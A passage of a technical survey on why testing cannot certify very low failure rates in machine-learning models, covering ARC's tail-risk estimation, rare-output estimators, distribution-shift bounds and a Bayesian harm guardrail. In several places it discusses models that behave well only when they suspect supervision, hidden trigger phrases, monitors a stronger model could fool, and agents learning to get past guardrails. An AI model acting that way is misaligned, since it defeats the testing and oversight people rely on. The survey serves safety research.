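The rule assumes that the tester recognises every failure and, as with any held-out test, that the model was finalised before testing. A developer who repairs a failure therefore needs fresh inputs for the next test.

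### Two models that differ on 1/n of inputs

Model A never fails, and model B behaves like A except on a set of inputs with total probability 1/n, where it always fails. A sample of n inputs misses that set with probability (1 − 1/n)^n, which is about 1/e, or 37%. When this happens, both models give the same outputs on every sampled input, so no analysis of the results can tell them apart.

Any procedure that approves or rejects a model based on n such results must treat A and B alike in the 37% of samples that miss the rare set. If it approves A at least 95% of the time, it therefore approves B at least 32% of the time (37% − 5%). A stricter procedure can lower this minimum only by rejecting A, the perfect model, more often.

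The same reasoning shows that after a clean test, any 95% limit that has to hold for every possible model must be at least about 3/n. Suppose a method reported a limit of 1/n after every clean test. A model with a failure rate just above 1/n would pass about 37% of n-example tests, and the reported limit would be wrong each time, far more often than the permitted 5%. A model that passes may have no rare failures, but the tester can't rule them out from the sample alone.

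The classical lower bound on error for a class of VC dimension d, 0.18(d − 1)/n, uses the same 37% chance that n examples miss an input of probability 1/n. A learner can only guess the labels of the rare inputs that its sample misses.

Doing better requires information beyond the n results. For a small enough program, a proof may cover every input. Testers may know that the dangerous inputs resemble common ones, so that failures on the two would usually occur together. They may also be able to test more heavily where failures are more likely. Finally, A and B have different weights even when their outputs on the sample agree, and someone who could interpret the weights might see the difference.

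### From failure rates to numbers of failures

A failure rate of 3/n sounds reassuring when n is a million, but it permits 3,000 expected failures in a billion uses.

| Failure rate | Chance that a million tests show no failure | Expected failures in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
| 10 in a million | 0.005% | 10,000 |
| 3 in a million | 5% | 3,000 |
| 1 in a million | 37% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 90% | 100 |
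| 1 in 100 million | 99% | 10 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9% | 1 |

In general, if a model passes n tests without a failure, the expected number of failures in its next n uses is at most three. A developer who wants that assurance for a whole deployment must test the model as many times as people will use it.

These figures are for a frozen model. A learner that receives the correct answer after each use and keeps updating can make far fewer errors. If it errs with probability c/t at step t, its expected number of errors up to step T is about c(ln T + 0.58). With c = 3, a model frozen after a million steps would make 3,000 errors in the next billion uses, while the updating learner would make about 21. But the total keeps growing, by about 2.3c errors for every tenfold increase in T. Somebody must also notice and correct each error, which may be impossible for the failures that matter most.

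In some settings the total number of mistakes is finite. Suppose one of the mail filter's 2^20 rules labels every message correctly. A learner can predict each label by a majority vote among the rules that have matched every label so far. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining rules, so the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, however long it runs and in whatever order the messages arrive.

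Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, first published in the 1960s, extends this idea to every sequence of bits that a program can generate. His predictor gives a program of K bits a weight of 2^(−K) and combines the predictions of all programs. If some K-bit program generates the true sequence, the predictor gives the whole sequence a probability of at least 2^(−K). Each time it predicts the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most 1/2. More than K errors would push the probability of the sequence below 2^(−K), so the predictor makes at most K errors. For random sources with computable probabilities, Solomonoff proved a similar finite limit on the total squared error of the predicted probabilities.

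No computer can run this predictor exactly, though approximations exist. Even the ideal version doesn't guarantee that any particular prediction is correct. A short program can print a billion zeros and then a one, so the predictor may make an error very late, and an observer can't tell whether it has already made its last error.

### When one failure costs a million times more

Most of the bounds above assume a loss between 0 and 1, which treats all mistakes as roughly comparable. Suppose instead that an ordinary mistake has a loss of one unit and a severe failure has a loss of a million. To use a theorem for bounded losses, we must divide every loss by a million, then multiply the resulting bound by a million. With n = 10⁶, Hoeffding's margin of 0.0012 becomes 1,224 units per use. Even if a test finds no failures of either kind, it only limits the average loss to three units per use, which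 is more than the model would incur by making an ordinary mistake every time.

The measured average loss can also be badly misleading. Suppose an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1 unit and a severe failure has a loss of 1 million. A model that makes ordinary mistakes on 1% of inputs and fails severely on one in a million has an average loss of 1.01 units, almost all of it from severe failures. But 37% of test sets with a million inputs would contain no severe failure, and on those the measured average would be about 0.01 units. It would take about 300 million test inputs without a severe failure to show, with 95% confidence, that severe failures add no more than 0.01 units to the average.

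If even one failure is unacceptable, the quantity to limit is the probability of at least one failure during the whole deployment, rather than an average. For N uses, each failing with probability p, this is about Np when Np is small. Keeping it below 1% over a billion uses requires p < 10⁻¹¹, and showing that p is this small takes 300 billion tests without a failure.

### Testing for very high reliability

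Aviation engineers faced this problem long before machine learning researchers did. A common target for the most critical aircraft systems is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, showing this at 95% confidence takes three billion failure-free hours, which is about 342,000 years for one system or 34 years for 10,000 copies running in parallel. Butler and Finelli (1993) concluded from calculations of this kind that testing can't establish such rates for software, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

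Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program for redundancy, each version fails on one input in 10,000, and the system follows the majority. If the versions fail independently, two or more fail together on about three inputs in 100 million. But someone has to show that they fail independently. Confirming by test that joint failures are that rare would take about 100 million clean runs, so the failures are again too rare for ordinary testing to reveal. Independence is also doubtful in practice. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together much more often than independence would predict.

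Littlewood and Strigini (1993) take a Bayesian approach in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. Someone who starts with no particular opinion about the failure rate and sees a system run for a period without failure should give it an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. By the same reasoning, after a million tests without failure, the chance that the next billion uses will all succeed is only about 0.1%.

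A more favourable prior improves the odds, but most of the improvement comes from the prior rather than the test. If we start by thinking models A and B equally likely, a clean test of n inputs raises the probability of A from 50% to only 73%. Confidence in extremely low failure rates must therefore rest mainly on other evidence, such as the simplicity of the design or a proof of correctness. Littlewood and Strigini examined several such sources of evidence and thought that none of them, alone or combined, could yet justify confidence in the low rates engineers wanted.

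Unlike an aircraft maker, an AI developer can run a billion test prompts in parallel on copies of a model, though judging the billion answers may be harder than generating them.

### Estimating a probability without seeing the event

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, is trying to get below the 1/n limit by using the structure of the model. ARC's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) considers a model, a distribution of inputs, and a "catastrophe detector" that examines each output. An output counts as catastrophic if it must not occur even once. The aim is to estimate the probability that an input from the distribution leads the model to trigger the detector, without having to find such an input.

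One motive is that a model might be deceptive, behaving well whenever it suspects a test and causing harm later. Such a model would probably misjudge its situation now and then, so it would be more likely than an honest model to trigger the detector. A rough estimate of that probability could be enough to tell the two apart.

Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how structure could help. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold together, each with probability one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Testers can estimate each condition's probability with about a million samples, so they need about three million in total, instead of the 10¹⁸ that direct sampling would need.

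The estimate in this example assumes that the three conditions are independent. If they always occur together, the true probability is one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. Knight and Leveson's programs show how easily this assumption can fail. ARC's researchers hope to detect such dependence by analysing how the model computes its output, rather than assuming independence blindly.

The Alignment Research Center first proposed describing the model's internal activations layer by layer, for example with a normal distribution at each layer, and carrying this description forward to the output. The Center also points out a serious flaw in this approach. If one layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the next computes the same function again and checks that the answers match, they always will. But a method that models each layer separately does not keep track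 of how the first answer was computed, so it treats the answers as two coin flips and puts the probability of a match at 50%.

Another general obstacle is that a network could be built to misbehave only on inputs that solve a hard logical puzzle, and estimating how many solutions such a puzzle has is, as far as anyone knows, computationally infeasible. ARC answers that its estimates need not be accurate for every conceivable network. If training has produced a model that sometimes chooses to cause harm, the training process contained the information that led to this. ARC hopes that an estimator that follows training can use that information, but it does not yet have a method for doing so.

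The approach also assumes an adequate detector. The default plan is to have a weaker, trusted AI system study each output at length, but a much more capable model might produce harmful outputs that the weaker one could not recognise. ARC acknowledges it doesn't know how to build a detector with the properties it needs.

### Experiments on rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several estimators on small language models with one, two or four layers. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or fragments of Python code. The rare event was a particular token becoming the model's top prediction. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind and then selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimator could run the model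 only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have missed the event entirely.

Two of their methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from an altered distribution in which the event is more common and then corrects for the change. Suppose an event has a probability of 10⁻⁹ under the original distribution and 1% under the altered one, and that each input that causes it is ten million times more likely under the altered one. Among 10,000 inputs drawn from the altered distribution, the event occurs about 100 times. Each occurrence counts as one ten-millionth of a case, which gives an estimate within roughly 10% of the true probability. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion inputs for the same accuracy.

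The difficulty is finding a suitable alteration. Wu and Hilton used the model's gradients to identify tokens that make the target output more likely. If the search misses the inputs that cause the event, the estimate is zero, and nothing indicates that it is wrong.

A third method, which avoids the search, records the model's final internal activations on n inputs, splits each into two uncorrelated parts, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 observations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The method treats the two parts as independent, although uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

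Importance sampling gave the best results, followed by the recombination method, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search for rare events, because some are practically impossible to find. For example, if a model computed a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that leads to a chosen output, but they could easily estimate the probability of that output by treating the hash as random.

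The ranking depended partly on a correction that a real user could not make. Many raw estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this correction and with a scoring rule that can handle zeros. The importance-sampling estimates often collapsed to zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombination method tended to overestimate.

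Parulekar and Liu's own method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. It starts with a population of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, copies them, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall below the threshold for survival. It then raises the threshold and repeats. If a tenth of the population survives each of eight rounds, the estimated probability is 10⁻⁸.

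This method had less overall bias than the others, and was the most accurate on the one-layer and four-layer models when over- and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, the recombination method did better because its errors were usually overestimates, so someone screening for catastrophic failures might well prefer the recombination method.

Parulekar and Liu state that their estimates don't certify anything. Their method samples from a distribution fitted to observed activations, and some of the sampled activations may not correspond to any possible text. The benchmark is also uncertain at the lowest probabilities, where a value of 10⁻⁹ is estimated from about four observed cases. The experiments all concern a single token in small models with artificial inputs, whereas the harmful behaviour people worry about would usually involve long answers or a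 series of actions.

### Extrapolating from observed extremes

A test that records only pass or fail discards information about how close the model came to failing. If testers can measure this margin, they can fit a curve to the near misses and extend it to actual failures.

The result then depends heavily on the curve. Suppose failure requires a score six standard deviations above its mean. Under a normal distribution, the probability is about one in a billion. Under a Student t distribution with five degrees of freedom, which has a similar shape but heavier tails, it is about one in 3,500. Wu and Hilton tested a simple extrapolation based on the normal distribution, and it did barely better than giving the same estimate for every token, even after they fitted its settings to the true probabilities.

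*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), by Erik Jones and co-authors, estimates the probability that a model gives a particular harmful answer to each test prompt. This probability can be estimated from the model's output probabilities even when it is far too small for the answer to appear in an ordinary test. The paper found that the largest of these values grows in a regular way with the number of prompts, and used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, to predict how it would continue. Suppose the largest value is 10⁻⁸ among 100 prompts, 10⁻⁷ among 1,000 and 10⁻⁶ among 10,000. If the pattern continued, it would be about 10⁻³ among ten million. The paper's forecasts covered up to 1,000 times as many prompts as its tests.

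Extrapolating from near misses can warn of failures that develop gradually out of weaker tendencies. It is less suited to a model that responds to one secret phrase, because such a model can have exactly the same near misses as a harmless one on every prompt without the phrase. The two-model argument therefore still applies. Extrapolation works only if the rare failures belong to the same pattern as the observed extremes, and we can't confirm from the observations that they do.

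### From random networks to trained ones

ARC has had more success with networks that have not been trained. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs. Their algorithm calculates the mean, variance and higher-order statistics of each layer's activations directly from the weights, without running the network on any input. They prove that, for wide enough networks, a version of this method needs less computation than sampling to reach a given average accuracy, by a factor proportional to the width.

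The advantage is greatest for rare events. If an event has probability p, the average squared error of plain sampling with N samples is about p/N, while always guessing zero has a squared error of p². Sampling is therefore worse than guessing zero whenever p is below 1/N. The experiments used networks of width 256 and gave the algorithm about as much computation as 5,695 samples would need. At probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N, the algorithm's typical error was less than 30% of the probability, and it beat the alternatives down to probabilities nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N.

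This shows that an estimator can go well below 1/N when it is given the exact input distribution and the weights, and the weights are random. The accuracy is averaged over random networks, so it isn't guaranteed for any particular one. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) explains why the method doesn't carry over directly to trained networks. The method starts from a normal distribution and tracks the simplest departures from it, but training can make more complicated departures important.

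Very small examples show most clearly how far work on trained networks has progressed. The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* describes networks that learned to find the second-largest number in a list. For one with ten parameters, the center's researchers predicted from the weights alone that it would err about once in 13,000 inputs, which closely matched the measured rate. They more or less understand another with 32 parameters. For one with 432 parameters, compared with the billions in a large language model, they could not match the efficiency of random sampling, and they said that doing so would be a major research breakthrough.

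According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, the center's researchers still need a way to identify the structure that training adds to a network, and they don't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of this. They also need a way to handle real inputs, such as the questions people put to a chatbot, whose distribution nobody can write down.

Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient analysis of its code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, reading them would be no better than testing the network, and the 1/n limit would apply again. ARC therefore plans to observe training and record the structures as they form.

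In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director gives the organisation about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. The riskiest bet seems to the director to be that explaining a network's behaviour takes not much more effort than training the network, and the director rates this as less likely than not. If the approach fails, the director thinks there is a good chance this will become clear within 6 to 12 months.

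## Inputs from a different distribution

The limit of 3/n after n clean tests, like nearly every bound described so far, applies only to inputs from P, the distribution that produced the examples. "Unseen data" in these theorems means fresh draws from P. But people often use a model on inputs from another distribution, Q. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) give the example of a spam filter trained on current users' mail and then used for a new user, whose mail has a different distribution. How much of the guarantee carries over to Q depends on how P and Q differ.

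### Two transfer inequalities

The total variation distance between P and Q, written TV(P, Q), is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of labelled inputs. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then

risk under Q ≤ risk under P + TV(P, Q).

Changing P into Q means moving an amount TV(P, Q) of probability from some inputs to others. In the worst case, all of it moves from inputs with loss 0 to inputs with loss 1, which raises the average loss by TV(P, Q). Ben-David and colleagues prove a version with one term for the change in inputs, 2 TV(P, Q), and a separate term for changes in the correct labels.

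The second inequality uses a ratio. If no labelled input is more than M times as likely under Q as under P, then

risk under Q ≤ M · risk under P,

because each input's contribution to the average loss grows at most M-fold. This holds for any loss that is never negative, however large. If a severe failure costs a million units, the first inequality has to add a million times the distance.

With M = 1,000 and a certified risk of 10⁻⁴ under P, the risk under Q is at most 10%. It reaches 10% if the model fails on every input of one kind and on no others, and that kind makes up one in 10,000 inputs under P and one in ten under Q. To guarantee a risk of 10⁻⁴ under Q, a developer would have to certify a risk of 10⁻⁷ under P. By the 3/n rule, that takes 30 million tests without a failure instead of 30,000.

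The table applies both inequalities to a certified risk of 10⁻⁴, or 0.01%. In the first two rows, the mix of inputs within each topic stays the same.

| Change from P to Q | TV(P, Q) | M | Limit from TV | Limit from M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One topic grows from 0.1% to 1% of inputs | 0.009 | 10 | 0.91% | 0.1% |
| A topic that was 0.1% of inputs becomes the only one | 0.999 | 1,000 | 99.9% | 10% |
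| 1% of inputs are of a kind that P never produces | 0.01 | infinite | 1.01% | none |
| All inputs are of a kind that P never produces | 1 | infinite | none | none |

M can grow quickly for a system that acts over many steps. If each new observation, given everything that preceded it, is at most 1.1 times as likely as under the original distribution, a whole task of 100 steps may be almost 14,000 times as likely.

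It is also large when somebody is looking for failures. Even if the failing inputs have a total probability of 10⁻⁴ under P, a person who finds one and sends it repeatedly will see the model fail every time. In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut treats jailbreaks (inputs designed to get past a language model's safety training) as this kind of adversarial distribution shift.

In practice we rarely know TV(P, Q) or M. Ben-David and colleagues note that no finite sample gives an accurate estimate of the distance between arbitrary distributions. Two samples of long messages will probably have no message in common even if they come from the same distribution, so we learn almost nothing about TV(P, Q) from the lack of overlap.

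### Where P gives no information

Suppose one of the mail filter's 20 listed words is "invoice", and the office that supplied the training messages never receives mail containing it. Adding "invoice" to a rule's list of junk words, or removing it, doesn't change how the rule classifies any message from that office, so both versions have the same training error and the same population risk under P. At another company, where half the messages contain "invoice" and no other listed word, one version classifies all of those messages correctly and the other misclassifies all of them.

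A million further messages from the first office would not help, because none of them contains the word. This is worse than a rare failure, which a large enough sample will probably reveal, because a failure with probability zero under P never appears in a sample from P. As n grows, a 1/n bound can therefore guarantee a risk under P as close to zero as we like while the risk under Q stays at 50%.

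In Plaut's example, a robot learns to make coffee on a worktop that holds only mugs and ingredients. If the worktop in its new home also has a vase, the training data don't determine whether breaking the vase is good, bad or neutral.

The same thing happened to a trained agent in CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over walls and gaps to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to collect it about 95% of the time. When researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ignored it and ran to the right-hand wall, still avoiding enemies competently. "Get the coin" and "go to the right-hand wall" earn the same reward on every training level, so more such levels could not have distinguished the two goals.

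A bound proved for P gives no reason to expect a model to perform well on new kinds of input, although models sometimes do, as Plaut acknowledges.

### Labelled examples from the new distribution

The most direct remedy is to test the model on labelled examples from Q. Zhu and colleagues, who certified small fine-tuned versions of a language model on four tasks, did this by testing each student on the three tasks it had not trained on. With m′ prompts from the new task and k answers to each, the guarantee at confidence 1 − δ is

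accuracy under Q ≥ measured accuracy under Q − (1 + 1/√k) · √(ln(2/δ) / (2m′)).

The formula has no term for the distance between P and Q, so it holds however different the tasks are. It also no longer includes the student's description length, because training did not use the new prompts. With 4,096 prompts, 64 answers to each and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 2.4 percentage points, compared with 6 to 11 for the students' own tasks.

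All twelve combinations of student and new task gave non-vacuous guarantees, and in nine the guaranteed accuracy was above the base model's accuracy. The mathematics student improved on the base model in all three other tasks, by as much as 25.9 points on general knowledge. The database student's guarantee on mathematics was 4.0 points below the base model's accuracy. No one could have predicted this from the student's database certificate, which covers only database queries.

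This is an ordinary held-out test on Q, and it needs a way to mark the answers. Zhu and colleagues could use programs that check mathematics, run code or execute database queries. The guarantee also no longer holds when Q changes. Their theorems exclude environments that shift between training and use, such as live online tools.

### Assumptions that link the two distributions

When labels from Q are scarce, a guarantee has to rest on some assumption about how P and Q are related. The best-known result of this kind is by Ben-David and colleagues, for a class H of rules that answer yes or no:

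risk under Q ≤ risk under P + D + J.

Any two rules in H disagree at some rate under P and at some rate under Q. D is the largest difference between these two rates over all pairs of rules in H. J, the joint error, is the smallest sum of risk under P and risk under Q that any single rule in H achieves.

To prove the bound, let h be the trained rule and h* the rule that achieves J. If h is wrong about an input, then either h* is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so the risk of h under Q is at most the risk of h* under Q plus their rate of disagreement under Q. That rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement under P. The rules can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement under P is at most the sum of their risks under P. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

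D is never larger than the total variation distance and may be much smaller, because it measures only the differences between P and Q that some pair of rules in H can detect. Unlabelled samples from P and Q are enough to estimate D when H has finite VC dimension.

Both D and J are needed, even if every message has the same correct label in both places. In the "invoice" example, one rule is right everywhere, so J is zero. But the rules "never junk" and "junk if it contains 'invoice'" never disagree at the first office and disagree on half the messages at the second, so D is at least 0.5. Now suppose H contains only "always junk" and "never junk", P produces only junk, and Q produces none. The two rules disagree on every message in both places, so D is zero. But the risk of "always junk" rises from 0 under P to 1 under Q, and J is 1. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) covers general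 impossibility results showing that a shared labelling rule is not enough when only one of D and J is small.

Nobody can measure J without labels from Q. Ben-David and colleagues note that anyone with enough labelled data from Q to estimate J would not need to adapt a rule learned on another distribution. In their experiments, which classified product reviews as positive or negative, they assumed that J was negligible because some words are positive or negative whatever the product.

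To approximate D, they trained a linear classifier to tell reviews of one type of product from reviews of another. The better it could separate them, the worse a rule trained on one type did on the other. The theory therefore identified a quantity that matters, but the bound's values were too large to be useful. With books or DVDs as the source and clothing as the target, the distance term alone was well above 1/2.

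They also asked when source data stop being worth using. For a classifier and a distance similar to those in the experiments, the answer is at about 3,130 labelled target examples. From that point, their bound is lowest when the learner ignores the source data, even if the source data are unlimited.

This approach helps little with over-parameterised models. In the table filter, any set of word combinations is the set on which some pair of tables disagrees, so D is the full total variation distance between the two input distributions. The error term for estimating D from samples falls below 1 only after about 700 million unlabelled messages from each source. As with bounds under P, a useful result for such a model needs a more specific assumption about what training does.

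### Declining to answer

A model that may decline some inputs can have a guarantee even when Q includes inputs that are rare or absent under P. If every input it answers is at most M times as likely under Q as under P, its probability of giving a wrong answer under Q is at most M times its risk under P, whatever the declined inputs are like. Deciding which inputs to decline is difficult.

One strict policy is for the filter to keep every rule that fits the training messages and label a new message only when all of those rules give it the same label. If the correct rule is in the class and holds under both the training distribution and Q, the filter never mislabels a message, whatever Q is. When "invoice" appears in an otherwise harmless message, the remaining rules give different labels and the filter passes the message to a person.

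However, this policy is almost useless for the table filter. The remaining tables give conflicting answers for every combination missing from the sample, so after 1,000 messages the filter can answer for fewer than 0.1% of combinations. The spare capacity of an over-parameterised model likewise allows rules that fit the sample but conflict almost everywhere else, unless something restricts which rules are considered.

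Practical systems therefore use rougher signals of unfamiliarity. Plaut and co-workers let the CoinRun agent ask for help from a mentor, who then controlled the character for the rest of the level. Several established methods for detecting unusual inputs did no better than asking at random at the start of a level. With one of the two best methods, the agent asked when its most probable action had a low probability. With the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step, so it was most likely to get help on levels where it had made no progress. Plaut points out that this second method works only because running to the wrong place does no harm in CoinRun. He describes the results as moderate at best, and suggests that a small yellow object in a new position is a subtler change than these methods usually have to detect.

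An agent that waits for help also needs a safe default, such as doing nothing, and not every task has one. Constant supervision would avoid relying on the agent to ask for help, but people are too few and too slow to check every action, and an AI supervisor may itself fail on unfamiliar inputs. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-deployment tests indicate that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

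### The argument from AI alignment

Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, often argue that i.i.d. guarantees don't cover the inputs that matter most. In Plaut's simple version of the argument, developers would presumably not release a system that behaved badly in training, so if it behaves badly in use, the likely cause is some difference between training and use. He allows for exceptions, including failures too rare to show up in training, failures that developers knew about and accepted, and harm from the interaction of several agents that are each safe alone.

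The most worrying case is a system that behaves well only when its input suggests that people are supervising it. If P contains only supervised situations, the system's risk under P is zero, and it meets every bound in this field. The change to unsupervised use is then the distribution shift that triggers the bad behaviour. Recent models often recognise tests, so test and use may differ systematically. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found lower success rates in safety evaluations than in comparable real use for all six models they studied. The tests made these models look worse than they were, but a gap in the other direction would be more dangerous.

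This argument is correct about what the theorems cover. It does not show that a given model will misbehave outside P, just as a loose bound does not show that the risk is high.

Some guarantees do not need the i.i.d. assumption. For example, Solomonoff's predictor makes at most K errors on any sequence that a K-bit program generates. This bound assumes no distribution, so a distribution shift cannot invalidate it. But it limits only the number of errors, not their severity, so if K = 1,000, any of the thousand permitted errors could be a disaster.

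The errors might also come at the worst time. Wrong answers have no serious consequences during training, but they may in use. One of the programs that the predictor combines might predict correctly throughout training and then go wrong when an error does the most damage. Until then, it loses no weight relative to the correct program, so if it started with more weight, the predictor will follow it. Without the i.i.d. assumption, "distribution shift" no longer applies as a technical term, but the difference between training and use remains.

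### A risk limit for each action

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a guarantee that bounds the probability of harm from each action an AI system considers in its current situation, rather than an average over P or Q. A guardrail can then block any action whose bound is too high.

The method starts from a countable list of theories about the world. Each theory assigns a probability to every possible series of observations, and to harm after any action in any situation. The system gives each theory a prior weight and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. It then looks for a theory that is still plausible and predicts a high probability of harm.

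For i.i.d. observations, the system picks the theory with the highest product of posterior weight and predicted harm. Bengio and colleagues prove that, after some number N of observations, the probability of harm under this theory is never lower than the true probability. But N depends on the unknown truth and on the data so, as with a universal rate, the user cannot tell whether the guarantee applies yet.

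The result for observations that are not i.i.d. holds from the start. Theories are ranked by posterior weight, and a theory is kept if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior weight of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true probability of harm is at most the highest value that any kept theory predicts, simultaneously for all times and actions.

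The proof uses the fact that the inverse of the true theory's posterior weight does not increase on average when that theory generates the data. By a version of Markov's inequality for whole sequences, the probability that the weight ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. If the weight never falls that low, the true theory always stays among those kept, because the weights sum to 1.

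Suppose three theories have posterior weights of 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and predict harm with probabilities of 0.01%, 1% and 50%. The weighted average is 0.16%. With α = 0.01, the system keeps the first two theories and the limit is 1%. At δ = 0.05, however, this limit is valid only if the true theory had a prior weight above 20%. If its prior weight could have been as low as one in a thousand, α must be below 0.00005. The system then keeps all three theories, and the limit is 50%.

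Bengio and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated slot machine with ten arms that explodes if it pays out too much. The rewards depend on a hidden string of ten bits, so there are 1,024 theories with equal prior weight, and a guarantee at δ = 0.05 requires α below about 0.00005. With α close to zero, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. Deaths were frequent when α was close to 1, because the guardrail blocked few actions. At high α, its estimates of the danger were usually too low for actions that had a 50% chance of causing an explosion.

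This approach answers part of the objection from alignment. A theory that matches the true one until the critical moment and then predicts "no harm" cannot lower the limit while the true theory is still in the set. But a theory that imitates the true one and predicts harm everywhere else can raise the limit, and Bengio and colleagues list such overcaution first among their open problems. In the "invoice" example, theories in which the word is harmless and theories in which it is dangerous would both remain in the set, so the guardrail would block the action or refer it to a person.

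The guarantee also depends on strong assumptions. The true theory must be among those considered, and the user needs a lower limit on its prior weight, which nobody can determine from the data. At run time, the system must compute the posterior and search for the most worrying theory, which is infeasible to do exactly for any rich set of theories. Bengio and colleagues suggest training a neural network to approximate both steps. That network would make its own errors on unfamiliar inputs, and an agent trying to get past the guardrail might learn to find those errors.
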